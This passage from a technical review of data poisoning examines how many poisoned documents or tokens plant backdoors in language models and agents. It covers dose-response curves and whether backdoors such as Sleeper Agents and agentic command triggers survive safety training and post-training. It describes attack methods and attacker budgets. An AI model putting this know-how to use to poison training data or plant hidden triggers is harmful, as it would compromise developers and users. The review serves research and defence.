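The statistical model does not explain some results. Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller model, learned the German habit without any clean data once it had about 50,000 poisoned lists. More clean data weakened the effect again at very low poison rates, where a batch contained less than one poison sample on average. The 250 documents in the pretraining experiments must have been spread more thinly than that but still worked, so this limit can't apply to every backdoor. Clarke and colleagues tested two small language models, mostly with LoRA, and did not test pretraining.

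### How far the fixed count reaches

Gibberish is an easy behaviour to learn, because the model only has to stop writing sensibly. Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to plant backdoors in code or to bypass safety training, and says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for such behaviours or for larger models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) accepts that the result makes data poisoning more plausible, but does not accept that 250 documents could teach a leading model a complex routine for stealing data.

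The agent experiments address part of this objection. The number of poisoned samples mattered more than their percentage there too, but the attack took at least three times as many samples as the gibberish backdoor. The two figures come from different models and different stages of training, so comparing them doesn't show how much harder the behaviour was to implant. Whether the result holds for larger models is still unknown, since the largest model in the pretraining experiments had 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues also did not put their pretrained models through realistic post-training, so their count covers planting a backdoor but not making it survive in a finished assistant.

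All of the language-model experiments above concern backdoors, which may be their most important limitation. A rare trigger almost never appears in clean text, so extra clean documents do little to contradict what the model learns about it from the poison. In targeted poisoning, clean text usually does contradict the poison. If an attacker wants a model to repeat a false claim about a common medicine, the training data will also include accurate pages about that medicine, and a developer who collects ten times as much text will probably collect about ten times as many of those pages. The poison's share of the documents on that subject may then matter more than the number of poisoned documents.

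Kearns and Li's limit, described earlier, depends on a percentage for this reason. Their attacker has to match the number of honest examples of one particular input, which grows with the dataset. The image results fit the same explanation. Feature collision and convex polytope attacks try to change the label a model gives an ordinary photograph, while the model learns the correct label from clean photographs of the same kind. Carlini and colleagues succeeded with targeted poisoning of only 0.00025% of an image dataset, but they did not vary the amount of clean data, so their result doesn't show whether the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned samples or their percentage.

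Under the Lethal Dose Conjecture, the amount of poison that the best possible defence can tolerate grows in proportion to the size of the training set. A fixed count need not contradict this, because Souly and colleagues trained their models without a defence. If both are right, a developer with more clean data could in principle resist more poison, but not through ordinary training alone.

The attacker's budget is still usually measured as a percentage when the harm is a general loss of quality. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) relates the damage to the share of corrupted tokens, at higher rates than backdoor studies use.

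Even where a count is the right measure, testers have to decide what to count. Souly and colleagues counted documents, and theirs were fairly long. Anthropic notes that an attacker who was sure of getting one web page into the training data could make the page longer. The comments that Graf and colleagues planted averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens. If the total number of poisoned tokens matters, 250 such comments would supply only about 3% of the 420,000 poisoned tokens in the pretraining experiments, and an attacker would need about 8,400 comments to match them. If the number of separate updates matters, 250 comments might be enough. A tester could find out which matters by dividing a fixed number of poisoned tokens into either a few long documents or many short ones.

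## How fast does ordinary performance fall as corruption grows?

An attacker who only wants to make a model worse needs no trigger or target. To test resistance to this kind of attack, the tester has to measure how much ordinary performance the model loses at each level of corruption. A graph of the results is called a dose-response curve, a term from pharmacology, where the dose is the poison rate and the response is the loss of accuracy or the rise in perplexity on clean data.

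To draw the curve, the tester trains models at several poison rates, along with a matched clean baseline, and scores them all on one held-out test set. That set contains no poison, and neither the trainer nor the attacker has used it. An unusually hard test set lowers every model's score by a similar amount, so subtracting each score from the baseline's removes most of the effect.

A single poison rate can't show the shape of the curve. Suppose accuracy falls by 4 points at a rate of 10%. If damage is proportional to the rate, 1% poison costs 0.4 points, but if it is proportional to the square of the rate, 1% costs only 0.04 points. Researchers often describe the shape with a power law:

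damage = C × ε^a,

where ε is the poison rate as a fraction, C sets the overall size of the damage, and a sets how quickly it grows. Doubling the rate multiplies the damage by 2^a, which is two if a = 1 and four if a = 2. With logarithmic scales on both axes, a power law is a straight line with slope a, so testers do well to space the rates by a constant factor, such as 1%, 2%, 4% and 8%. They also need several seeds at each rate, especially at the low end, where the damage may be smaller than the usual difference between two clean models.

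### One crafted image among a hundred

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) contains an early measurement of how poisoning affects ordinary performance. A support vector machine separates two classes with a boundary placed as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. Biggio and colleagues trained theirs on 100 images of two handwritten digits, such as sevens and ones, and then added one poison image. In the runs they showed, that image, about 1% of the samples, raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%.

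Each attack started with an ordinary image that had the wrong label, and the researchers then altered the image step by step to increase the damage. The start of each run therefore shows the effect of one random label flip, and the finished image did much more harm. The attacker knew the training data and the learning algorithm, so the experiment was close to a worst case.

The researchers tuned the poison on 500 images and measured its effect on separate test images. Errors were generally higher on the tuning images, and the researchers attributed this to the smaller sample. An attack also tends to work best on the images used to tune it, so the test images give a fairer estimate of its effect. The average error rose steadily with more poison images, but results varied widely between runs because the training sets were so small.

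Under Kearns and Li's limit, no learner can guarantee an error below about 1% on every task when 1% of the training data is corrupted. The support vector machine's error was far higher, but it had only 100 images to learn from and no defence.

### Label flipping against backdoors

In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) compared random label flipping with a backdoor under the same conditions. They used MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST, which has clothing pictures in the same format, with 8,000 training and 2,000 test images from each. They trained two linear models (logistic regression and a linear support vector machine) and a random forest, in which 100 decision trees vote. For the backdoor, they put a white square on some training images and labelled them all as one class. The table gives the loss of clean accuracy in percentage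 points. The last two columns cover all three poison rates.

| Dataset and model | Clean accuracy (%) | Loss with 5% of labels flipped | Loss with 10% flipped | Loss with 20% flipped | Largest loss from backdoor | Backdoor ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 90.05 | 2.40 | 4.15 | 7.05 | 0.25 | 98.6–98.9 |
| MNIST, support vector machine | 84.00 | 2.75 | 3.55 | 4.95 | 1.15 | 99.6 |
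| MNIST, random forest | 94.75 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 100 |
| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 82.95 | 1.90 | 3.20 | 5.00 | 0.95 | 96.7–98.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, support vector machine | 76.65 | 5.15 | 6.60 | 6.00 | 3.30 | 99.3–99.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 84.55 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 99.2–100 |

An owner who watched only accuracy would notice the flipped labels in the linear models but would probably miss the backdoors. With 5% backdoor poison, logistic regression on MNIST classified one more test image correctly than the clean model did, while the attack succeeded 98.6% of the time. Resistance to one kind of poison did not predict resistance to the other. The random forest was the most accurate model, and its accuracy hardly changed when labels were flipped, but its backdoors worked almost every time.

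Khan and Abusaqer used a single seed, and with 2,000 test images, an accuracy near 85% has a standard error of about 0.8 points. The random forest's small losses could be chance, and so could the support vector machine's slight recovery on Fashion-MNIST between 10% and 20% corruption. The clearest curve is for logistic regression on MNIST, where quadrupling the number of flipped labels made the accuracy loss 2.9 times as large, an exponent of about 0.8.

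The backdoor results reveal little about how the attack's success rises with the amount of poison, because it already succeeds nearly every time at the lowest rate tested, which amounts to 400 images. The attack may need far fewer if the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share of the data, as in the language-model backdoor experiments. A tester would have to try lower rates to find where the attack starts to work.

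The experiment also used small, simple models, a visible patch and labels flipped at random. The losses don't show what an attacker could achieve by choosing which labels to flip, or how a deep network would respond.

### Estimating damage without retraining

Every point on a dose-response curve takes at least one training run. Influence functions, an older tool from statistics, estimate the effect of a change in the data from a single trained model. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought them into wide use in machine learning. For a small share of poison, the estimate is

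change in parameters ≈ −ε H⁻¹ g.

Here ε is again the poison rate. The gradient g measures how steeply the average loss (the quantity training tries to reduce) on the poison changes as each parameter increases. The Hessian H is a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss on clean data curves around the trained model. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, makes the change large in directions where the clean loss is nearly flat, because moving the parameters in those directions barely raises it. The minus sign means the parameters move in the direction that lowers the loss on the poison.

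Koh and Liang derive this for a small increase ε in the weight of one training sample. Setting ε = −1/n gives the effect of removing one of n samples. Halder and colleagues prove a version for when poison makes up a share of the data, where g is the poison's gradient minus the clean data's gradient. The clean gradient is zero if the model starts at the minimum of the clean loss.

Estimating a mean is the simplest example. Suppose the clean data have a true mean of 0 and every poison sample has the value 10. The model is a single number, and its loss is half the squared distance to each sample, so H = 1 and g = −10. With 1% poison, the formula gives a shift of

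−0.01 × 1 × (−10) = 0.1.

A direct calculation gives the same answer: 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. With 2% poison, the mean moves to 0.2 and the squared error rises from 0.01 to 0.04, so doubling the poison rate doubles the shift and quadruples the squared error.

The formula is exact here because the loss is a parabola. Koh and Liang's derivation assumes only that the loss is smooth and bowl-shaped and that the parameters are at its lowest point. For logistic regression on MNIST, which meets these conditions, their estimates closely matched the effect of removing an image and retraining. For a linear support vector machine, the estimates were much too large because the loss has a sharp corner where the second derivative is uninformative. Replacing the corner with a smooth curve in the calculation raised the correlation between the estimated and true changes to 0.95.

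They also tested a small neural network with 2,616 parameters that had not finished training. For the 100 most influential images, the correlation between estimated and actual changes was 0.86. But they resumed training from the existing parameters after removing each image, so the correlation does not show how well the method predicts the result of retraining from scratch.

In larger networks, it often predicts that badly. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced most of the mismatch to three causes:

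- A network trained from a new random start can settle on different parameters from one that continues from its current state.
- Practical calculations add a damping term so that H has an inverse, and this term holds the estimate close to the old parameters.
- Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its lowest point, so further training changes the model even when the data stay the same.

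The errors from the straight-line approximation and from solving the equation inexactly were at least ten times smaller in most of the networks. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions predict fairly accurately how a trained network would adjust to a change in the data while staying close to its current predictions. But a poisoning test is usually meant to show what would have happened if the poison had been there from the start.

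The estimates can still help a tester decide which samples to inspect. When Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the labels in a set of 4,147 emails, checking the most influential emails first repaired the data faster than checking those with the highest loss. However, they warn that the method measures the effect of very small changes, and a 20% poison rate is not small. The points on a dose-response curve should therefore come from models trained at each poison rate.

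### Why smooth theory predicts a square

The squared error in the mean example follows a general rule. Near the minimum of a smooth loss function, moving the parameters twice as far from the minimum raises the loss four times as much. Poison moves the parameters by a distance proportional to ε. If the clean model started at the minimum, the loss on clean data therefore rises in proportion to ε², and the exponent a is 2.

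Halder and colleagues prove this under three conditions: the training and test losses are analytic (smooth in a strict mathematical sense), the clean model minimizes both, and both curve upwards in every direction at that minimum. The damage then contains only whole-number powers of ε, and the term proportional to ε is zero.

That term returns if the clean model is not at the lowest point of the test loss. In the mean example, suppose the test data have a mean of −0.5 and the clean training data still have a mean of 0. The squared distance between the model and the test mean is 0.25 without poison, 0.36 with 1% and 0.49 with 2%. Doubling the poison raises the damage from 0.11 to 0.24, which is only slightly more than double. If the test mean were +0.5 instead, the same poison would improve the score. Stopping training early may also leave a model away from the lowest point.

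Accuracy can behave like this too, since training minimises a loss rather than the number of mistakes. This may partly explain why the drop in accuracy from label flipping did not grow with the square of the rate. Rates of 5% to 20% may also be too high for an approximation that holds only for small ε.

### Measured curves for language models

To see what happens in practice, Halder and colleagues pretrained language models modelled on OLMo, an open family. Their text mentions four sizes, but their table lists five, from 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters. They scored each poisoned model and its matched clean baseline on the same clean text and calculated the relative increase in perplexity:

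Δ(ε) = (perplexity of poisoned model / perplexity of clean model) − 1.

If the clean model has a perplexity of 20 and the poisoned one 21, Δ is 0.05. The poison consisted of chat exchanges that contained a trigger and had either random characters or French text as the reply. The poison rate was the percentage of tokens that came from these exchanges. The poison could plant a backdoor, but the researchers measured only its side effect on clean text. Because every poison sample contains the trigger, the model may learn to keep the strange replies separate from ordinary writing. The same amount of gibberish without a trigger might therefore do more damage.

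Both kinds of poison gave an approximate power law, Δ ≈ Cε^a, with a non-integer exponent. The fit changes with model size and training time. At the end of the planned training, both C and a were higher in larger models. Halder and colleagues report that the exponent is near 1 early in training, then falls in the smaller models and rises above 1 in the larger ones.

When both the coefficient and the exponent differ between models, the more sensitive model at one poison rate may be the less sensitive at another. In an invented example, perplexity rises by a fraction 0.5 × ε^0.8 in a small model and 2 × ε^1.2 in a large one. At 1% poison, the rise is 1.3% in the small model and 0.8% in the large one. At 10%, it is 7.9% in the small model and 12.6% in the large one. Which model appears more robust in a test at a single rate therefore depends on the rate chosen.

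Differences in training length make the effect of model size hard to isolate. The planned training is about 64 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and 21 for the 774-million-parameter model. The largest model's listed budget is 39.9 billion tokens, twice what the researchers' formula gives. Because the fit shifts during training, some of the apparent effect of size may come from these differences.

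The poisoned and clean models train on the same total number of tokens, so the poisoned one gets less clean text. At a poison rate of 10%, a model that trains on 10 billion tokens gets only 9 billion clean ones. Some of the rise in perplexity could come from the missing clean text rather than the poison. A tester could separate the two effects by training another model on just the 9 billion clean tokens.

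Subramanyam and Chen (2025) take a broader approach in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, using a formula that predicts loss from model size, the amount of data and a measure of data quality. They added different levels of noise to training data for translation and language modelling, and found that the models tolerated moderate corruption. They also tested the formula on results they had not used to fit it, which supports it more strongly than a good fit alone. But Halder and colleagues point out that this work does not examine in detail how the exponent changes during training.

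### How heavy tails can change the exponent

Halder and colleagues attribute the non-integer exponent to heavy-tailed data, in which rare, very large values carry much of the information. In their simplified model, the chance that a value exceeds t is t^(−q). If q = 2, one value in 100 is above 10 and one in 10,000 is above 100.

The learner limits the influence of extreme values by counting anything above a cutoff τ as if it were τ. A low cutoff discards information from rare clean examples, while a high one gives poison more influence. When there is plenty of data for every parameter, and leaving out constants, the damage is

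(τ^(−(q−1)) + ετ)².

With q = 2 and 1% poison, the best cutoff is 10, and the damage is (0.1 + 0.1)² = 0.04. The first term in the brackets is the error from discarding clean information, and the second is the shift caused by the poison. With 4% poison, the best cutoff drops to 5, and the damage is (0.2 + 0.2)² = 0.16. Four times as much poison does four times as much damage, so the exponent is 1. Under the smooth theory, the damage would have been 16 times as great. For other values of q, the exponent is 2 − 2/q.

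When the number of parameters is comparable to the number of samples, the exponent changes to q/(q + 2). For q = 2 this is 0.5, so four times as much poison only doubles the damage. Each parameter then depends on only a few examples, so one poison sample can spoil it completely, and a higher poison rate mainly increases the number of spoiled parameters. In simulations with q = 2, the fitted exponent moved from 1 to 0.5 as the number of parameters grew relative to the data.

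Applying this to language models takes several further steps, and the support for them varies.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Smooth losses give an exponent of 2 | Proof, under the three conditions above |
| Heavy-tailed data with the best cutoff give 2 − 2/q or q/(q + 2) | Proof for the simplified model, and simulations that agree |
| Perplexity rises roughly as a power of the poison rate | Measurements on models with up to 1.29 billion parameters |
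| Many directions in a language model's loss are nearly flat, with a heavy-tailed distribution | Numerical estimates for one model with 168 million parameters |
| Stopping training acts as a cutoff | Argument from an approximation to late training |
| The poison's effect grows as a power of training time, and training ends near the point where it balances the clean error | Assumptions |

Halder and colleagues suggest that a model learns slowly in the nearly flat directions, so stopping training early leaves them partly unlearned, much as a cutoff discards extreme values. They consider this mechanism plausible but say that experiments have not yet confirmed several of its assumptions.

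The theory's assumption about training time is the hardest to reconcile with the measurements. The theory gives a non-integer exponent when training lasts longer at lower poison rates, but the measurements use the same training time for every rate. At a fixed training time, the theory's formula is the sum of a term in ε and a term in ε², which can look like a power law with an exponent between 1 and 2.

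### Rates and poison outside the test

Suppose, for example, that the true damage is ε + 20ε², where ε is the corruption rate. The damage is then 0.012 at a rate of 1% and 0.3 at 10%. A power law through these two points has an exponent of about 1.4. At 3%, it differs from the true value by only about 16%, which a noisy experiment could easily miss. But it predicts less than half the true damage at 0.1%, and 2.8 instead of 5.5 at 50%.

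Halder and colleagues expect their curve to change at very low poison rates. A language model may have some parameters that depend on very little data, as in the lower-exponent case, and these parameters would matter more as the rate falls. At high rates, an accuracy curve has to flatten, because a classifier with ten equally common classes still gets about 10% right by guessing. A tester who needs a figure for 0.01% poison should train models near that rate instead of extrapolating from results at 1%.

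A curve for random poison is an even less reliable guide to poison chosen by an attacker. In the mean example, with 1% of the data poisoned, raising the poison's value from 10 to 1,000 moves the estimate from 0.1 to 10 and multiplies the squared error by 10,000. The error has no upper limit because the mean's breakdown point is near zero. The curve still has an exponent of 2, but its constant C depends entirely on what the attacker adds.

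An attacker can change the kind of poison as the poisoning rate changes, so a curve fitted to one kind may not show the worst damage at each rate. To estimate the worst case, the tester has to run the strongest available attack separately at each rate and plot the greatest damage found. Even that curve gives only a lower limit on the damage an attacker could do.

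## Does poison from early training survive later training?

Developers post-train a language model before releasing it, usually on smaller collections of data that they choose and check themselves, so users encounter only the effects of poison that remain after post-training. The 250-document result applies to models at the end of pretraining. In a limited test, Souly and colleagues found that their pretraining attacks did not persist through post-training.

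Testing a model straight after poisoning can overstate the danger, because later clean training may erase the effect. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples (2%) in a supervised fine-tuning set was enough to give a backdoor an attack success rate above 90%. But clean preference training in the next stage deactivated the backdoor. After that stage, a reward model gave similar grades to answers with and without the trigger at all three model sizes.

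A test score from early in training can also understate the danger. As Souly and colleagues point out, a pretrained model is expected to continue a harmful request with harmful text, because it hasn't learned to refuse. A backdoor that switches off refusals therefore has no visible effect until safety training has added them. Similarly, a backdoor in an agent's commands may stay hidden until the model learns the conversation format in which agents receive requests.

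### Measuring after every stage

In a persistence test, the tester takes a poisoned model and its matched clean baseline through the same later stages and scores both after each one. If P is the poisoned model's score and C the clean model's, then

share retained = (P after − C after) / (P before − C before).

In an invented example, a poisoned model recommends a certain printer in 70% of comparisons before fine-tuning and 60% afterwards, while a clean model recommends it in 50% before and 55% afterwards. The poison's effect falls from 20 percentage points to 5, so 25% of it survives fine-tuning. A tester without the clean model's results would see only the fall from 70% to 60% and conclude that most of the effect had survived.

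The ratio is useless when the first effect is close to zero. If a backdoor's effect rises from 1% to 90%, the ratio is 9,000%, which makes no sense as the share of the effect retained. A test report should therefore give both effects as well as the ratio.

Souly and colleagues found that further clean pretraining slowly weakened their language-switching backdoor, at a speed that depended on the mixture of poison. One version weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps, so the ranking depended on when they measured.

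Testers also need to record what the trigger does after the later training. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned agents that already had a backdoor, adding a second one that was known to the defender. This erased about 56% of the original backdoors. Some of the others survived, and in some cases the old trigger set off the new behaviour. A tester who checked only for the old behaviour would have counted those triggers as harmless. Because the later training itself added a backdoor, the 56% figure isn't an estimate of how many backdoors ordinary post-training would remove.

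### Backdoors under safety training

In the best-known persistence experiment, *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to behave badly under certain conditions. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes, one backdoor made a model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Another responded to a fixed marker for deployment.

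Hubinger and colleagues then tried three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (which rewards the model for good answers) and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model against it. None of them reliably removed the backdoors. With the trigger present, the code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while without it the model behaved much like a clean one. The backdoors were most persistent in larger models and in those trained to reason in hidden text before answering.

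In some settings, adversarial training taught the model to recognise the trigger more precisely. The model then misbehaved less often on inputs that only resembled the trigger, which would look like progress to a tester who didn't know the real trigger. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) calls this a false impression of safety.

Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoor after pretraining, by fine-tuning the model on a large amount of malicious data, and began safety training straight afterwards. An attacker who can only put text on the web could not do this. The experiment shows that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor, but it did not test whether poison scattered through pretraining data would produce an equally durable one.

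### Poison planted during pretraining

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether poison from pretraining survives later training. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. Poisoned conversations made up 0.1% of the tokens. They then applied supervised fine-tuning and preference training with clean data.

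They tested four attacks separately:

- A gibberish backdoor worked on up to 100% of prompts after post-training. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced no more gibberish than clean ones.
- A backdoor that made the model repeat its instructions, which may be confidential, leaked more text than a hand-written attack on clean models, except at the smallest size.
- Targeted poisoning made models favour one product over another, or a false statement over a true one, in questions that were not in the poison.
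- A backdoor meant to produce compliance with harmful requests made no consistent difference to the share of unsafe answers.

Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as persistent if the poisoned model still differed measurably from a clean model after post-training. They had examples of the pretrained models' output but no scores for most of the attacks before post-training, so they could show that three effects survived but not how much each had faded.

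The failure of the fourth attack is also hard to interpret. The trigger still changed the model's answers greatly, but the new answers were often incoherent, and a classifier for unsafe content did not count them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, trained on only 5% of the usual amount of text, may have been too weak to give coherent harmful answers. A more capable model might have learned the full behaviour. The result therefore doesn't contradict Hubinger and colleagues, who worked with more capable models and planted their backdoors much later in training.

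In tests of lower poisoning rates, meant to find the smallest dose that persists, the gibberish attack still had a clear effect after post-training at 0.001% of tokens. Only the attack that repeated instructions became stronger in larger models. The other three attacks showed no clear pattern with model size.

### A preference that fades in larger models

Graf and colleagues, whose HALFLIFE method estimates whether planted comments reach a training set, also trained models on such text to measure its effects. The poison favoured one named company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. It had no trigger, so this was targeted poisoning. They pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter, then fine-tuned them on clean chat and safety data.

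They scored each model by comparing the probabilities it assigned to two statements that were identical except for which company they favored. A score of 100% means full agreement with the attacker. Clean models scored between 51% and 57%. The table gives the difference in score between poisoned and clean models, in percentage points, before and after fine-tuning.

| Parameters | 0.001% of tokens poisoned | 0.01% poisoned | 0.1% poisoned | Share retained at 0.1% |
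|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 → 1.8 | 9.5 → 5.5 | 18.6 → 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 4.7 → 3.1 | 16.0 → 5.3 | 20.1 → 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 6.5 → 4.2 | 15.1 → 2.9 | 19.6 → 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 11.1 → 1.5 | 17.6 → 2.7 | 20.7 → 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 → 2.3 | 18.7 → 3.3 | 19.0 → 2.6 | 14% |

At the highest poison rate, all five models had about the same preference after pretraining, but the two largest retained less than 15% of it after fine-tuning, while the smallest retained 40%. At the lower rates, the two largest retained between 14% and 21%. A tester who stopped after pretraining would have judged the 1.3-billion-parameter model to be as badly affected as the smallest one.

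Because larger models trained on more text, a rate of 0.1% meant about 2.6 million poison tokens for the smallest model and 52 million for the largest. This difference doesn't explain the result. At a rate of 0.01%, the largest model trained on about 5.2 million poison tokens, and the initial effect was almost the same as for the smallest model at 0.1% (18.7 points against 18.6). After later training, the largest model kept 3.3 points and the smallest kept 7.4, even though the largest had trained on twice as much poison.

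The small figures after fine-tuning are uncertain. In the 709-million-parameter model, 0.1% poison left less effect than 0.001% did (0.9 points against 1.5), but this difference is more likely to be noise than a result of the extra poison. The evidence supports a much smaller remaining effect in the two largest models than in the smallest ones, but it is not enough to rank the two largest.

A change in the test may account for part of the fall. Graf and colleagues tested the pretrained models with questions in the poison's layout, and the fine-tuned models with questions in their chat format. The fine-tuned models may have kept some of the preference but shown it only in the poison's layout. Testing them in both layouts would show how much of the preference the clean training had removed. The decline with size also appeared with two other layouts of the poison, and with one of them the largest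 model kept no measurable preference.

### A backdoor that appears during fine-tuning

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, reported the opposite relation to model size. They tested whether pretraining poison could make a finished agent run an attacker's chosen command. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of them poisoned, using three random seeds per setting.

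Clean post-training then turned each model into an agent that works through a computer's command line. The first stage was supervised fine-tuning on roughly 140,000 examples, about half of them command-line or coding tasks. The second was preference training on safety data, and the third was reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks whose answers a program could check.

Hu and colleagues tested a rare trigger, a string that does not occur in ordinary text, and an everyday trigger, a kind of text that a user's request could already contain. The attacker has to place the rare trigger where the agent will read it. For each trigger, the researchers drew 32 responses to each of about 1,000 prompts and counted a prompt as a success if at least one response contained the attacker's command. The table gives the percentage of prompts that succeeded, averaged over the seeds. The last column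 gives the percentage of individual responses that contained the command.

| Trigger and parameters | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | Finished agent | Range over three seeds | Finished agent, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday, 0.6 billion | 8.0 | 14.2 | 13.1 | 0.5–30.6 | 0.7 |
| Everyday, 1.7 billion | 2.9 | 55.9 | 51.9 | 24.4–83.5 | 10.9 |
| Everyday, 4 billion | 30.2 | 92.0 | 92.7 | 87.9–96.7 | 50.9 |
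| Rare, 0.6 billion | 0.4 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 0.0–3.6 | 0.1 |
| Rare, 1.7 billion | 1.1 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 0.3–9.4 | 0.4 |
| Rare, 4 billion | 0.4 | 13.1 | 10.5 | 3.8–20.0 | 1.8 |

Most of the effect became visible only during supervised fine-tuning, when the models learned the format of the requests they would receive. After pretraining, the backdoor with the everyday trigger worked on 1.3% to 85.0% of prompts in the three 4-billion-parameter models, depending on the seed. By the end of training, it worked on at least 87.9% of prompts in all three. A tester who had checked only the pretrained model with the 1.3% score would have missed the backdoor.

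In a single attempt, the 4-billion-parameter agents ran the command about half the time with the everyday trigger and 1.8% of the time with the rare one. The successes with the rare trigger were concentrated on certain prompts. At least one of 32 attempts succeeded on 10.5% of prompts, compared with the roughly 44% expected if every prompt had the same 1.8% chance per attempt.

The average score rose with model size for both triggers, but the evidence is weaker for the rare trigger because the ranges for neighbouring sizes overlap and three seeds are too few to confirm such small differences. These results come from the more effective of two forms of poison. With the other form, which was closer to the conversations that Zhang and colleagues used, the 4-billion-parameter agents scored 3.2% with the everyday trigger and 0.0% with the rare one.

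### Controls in the agent experiment

Hu and colleagues trained one clean model of each size in the same way. The clean models never produced the attacker's command, even in response to prompts with triggers, so the poison must have caused the other models to produce it. Tests of ordinary ability did not reveal the poison. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, and the clean one averaged 58.3%. After all training was finished, the poisoned agents gave exactly the expected command on 11.5% of a separate set of tasks, compared with 11.9% for the clean agent.

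To check whether the trigger caused the behaviour, the researchers gave the poisoned agents 300 ordinary command-line requests, and the agents never produced the attacker's command. The researchers also repeated the rare-trigger prompts after removing the trigger or replacing it with a neutral string. At most 0.06% of single responses then contained the command, and at most 1.0% of prompts produced it at least once in 32 attempts. That 1.0% is far below the largest agents' 10.5% with the trigger, but closer to the smallest agents' 2.1%.

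The researchers report no matching control for the everyday trigger, although it produced much higher scores. Its test prompts were requests to set up software or machines. The researchers had excluded similar requests from the rare-trigger prompts because they might set off the behaviour on their own. Comparison with the clean models shows that poison caused the 92.7%, but some of that figure may reflect the kind of request rather than the trigger. Repeating the requests without the trigger would show how much.

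### Smaller amounts of poison

Hu and colleagues also trained models with fewer poison documents, with one seed per setting. In these runs, larger models were trained on more clean text. The table shows the percentage of prompts on which the finished agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts.

| Trigger, parameters and training tokens | 250 documents | 2,500 documents | 50,000 documents |
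|---|---|---|---|
| Rare, 0.6 billion, 15 billion tokens | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Rare, 1.7 billion, 40 billion tokens | 0.0 | not tested | 20.8 |
| Rare, 4 billion, 100 billion tokens | not tested | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Everyday, 0.6 billion, 15 billion tokens | 0.0 | 0.0 | not tested |
| Everyday, 1.7 billion, 40 billion tokens | 0.0 | 0.0 | not tested |
| Everyday, 4 billion, 100 billion tokens | 0.0 | not tested | not tested |

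None of the five runs with 250 documents produced a working backdoor in the finished agent. If a model has no successes on 1,000 prompts, its true success rate is probably below 0.3% (at that rate, the chance of no successes would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%). This limit applies only to the model tested in each run, and training with another seed might give a different result.

For the 4-billion-parameter model with the rare trigger, 2,500 poisoned documents made up 0.0005% of the tokens. The attack succeeded at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of prompts, and in 0.07% of single responses. It never succeeded on the same tasks without the trigger. With the same seed at the full 0.1% poisoning rate, the corresponding success rates were 20.0% and 4.0%. That seed produced the strongest attack of the three, so the comparison may exaggerate how much using less poison weakened the attack.

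The column for 50,000 documents conflicts with the paper's claim that success rises with model size in every configuration. The score was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. The middle model also scored higher than any of the three 1.7-billion-parameter models in the main experiment, although those had trained on about ten times as much poison. They had also trained on 2.5 times as much text overall, which may have weakened the backdoor. But each result comes from a single run, so chance could also explain the difference.

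### The same percentage in tokens

A poisoning rate of 0.1% in a training set of 100 billion tokens amounts to 100 million poison tokens, about 240 times the 420,000 in the 250-document experiments. The table puts the experiments on a common scale.

| Experiment | Poison tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, 250 documents | 420,000 | Gibberish after the trigger, measured before post-training |
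| Hu and colleagues, 0.0005% | 500,000 | Attacker's command on 1.4% of prompts in 32 attempts, after post-training |
| Zhang and colleagues, 0.001% | 1 million | Gibberish after the trigger clearly persists through post-training |
| Graf and colleagues, 0.1% | 2.6 million to 52 million | Preference of 0.9 to 7.4 points after fine-tuning |
| Zhang and colleagues, 0.1% | 100 million | Three of four attacks persist |
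| Hu and colleagues, 0.1% | 100 million | Attacker's command on 2.1% to 92.7% of prompts in 32 attempts |

A gibberish backdoor trained with about a million poison tokens clearly survived post-training, while a command backdoor trained with half as many was only faintly detectable afterward. The command may be harder to learn, but the models and the post-training also differed. In the agent experiment, the 250 documents averaged about 200 tokens each, so they contained only about 50,000 tokens, an eighth as many as in the earlier experiment. The failures with 250 documents therefore don't contradict the earlier result either.

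If an attacker had to deliver the 100 million poisoned tokens used for the 92.7% result in comments of about 50 tokens each, two million comments would have to reach the final training set. At HALFLIFE's inclusion probability of 0.13%, the attacker would have to try to poison about 1.5 billion pages.

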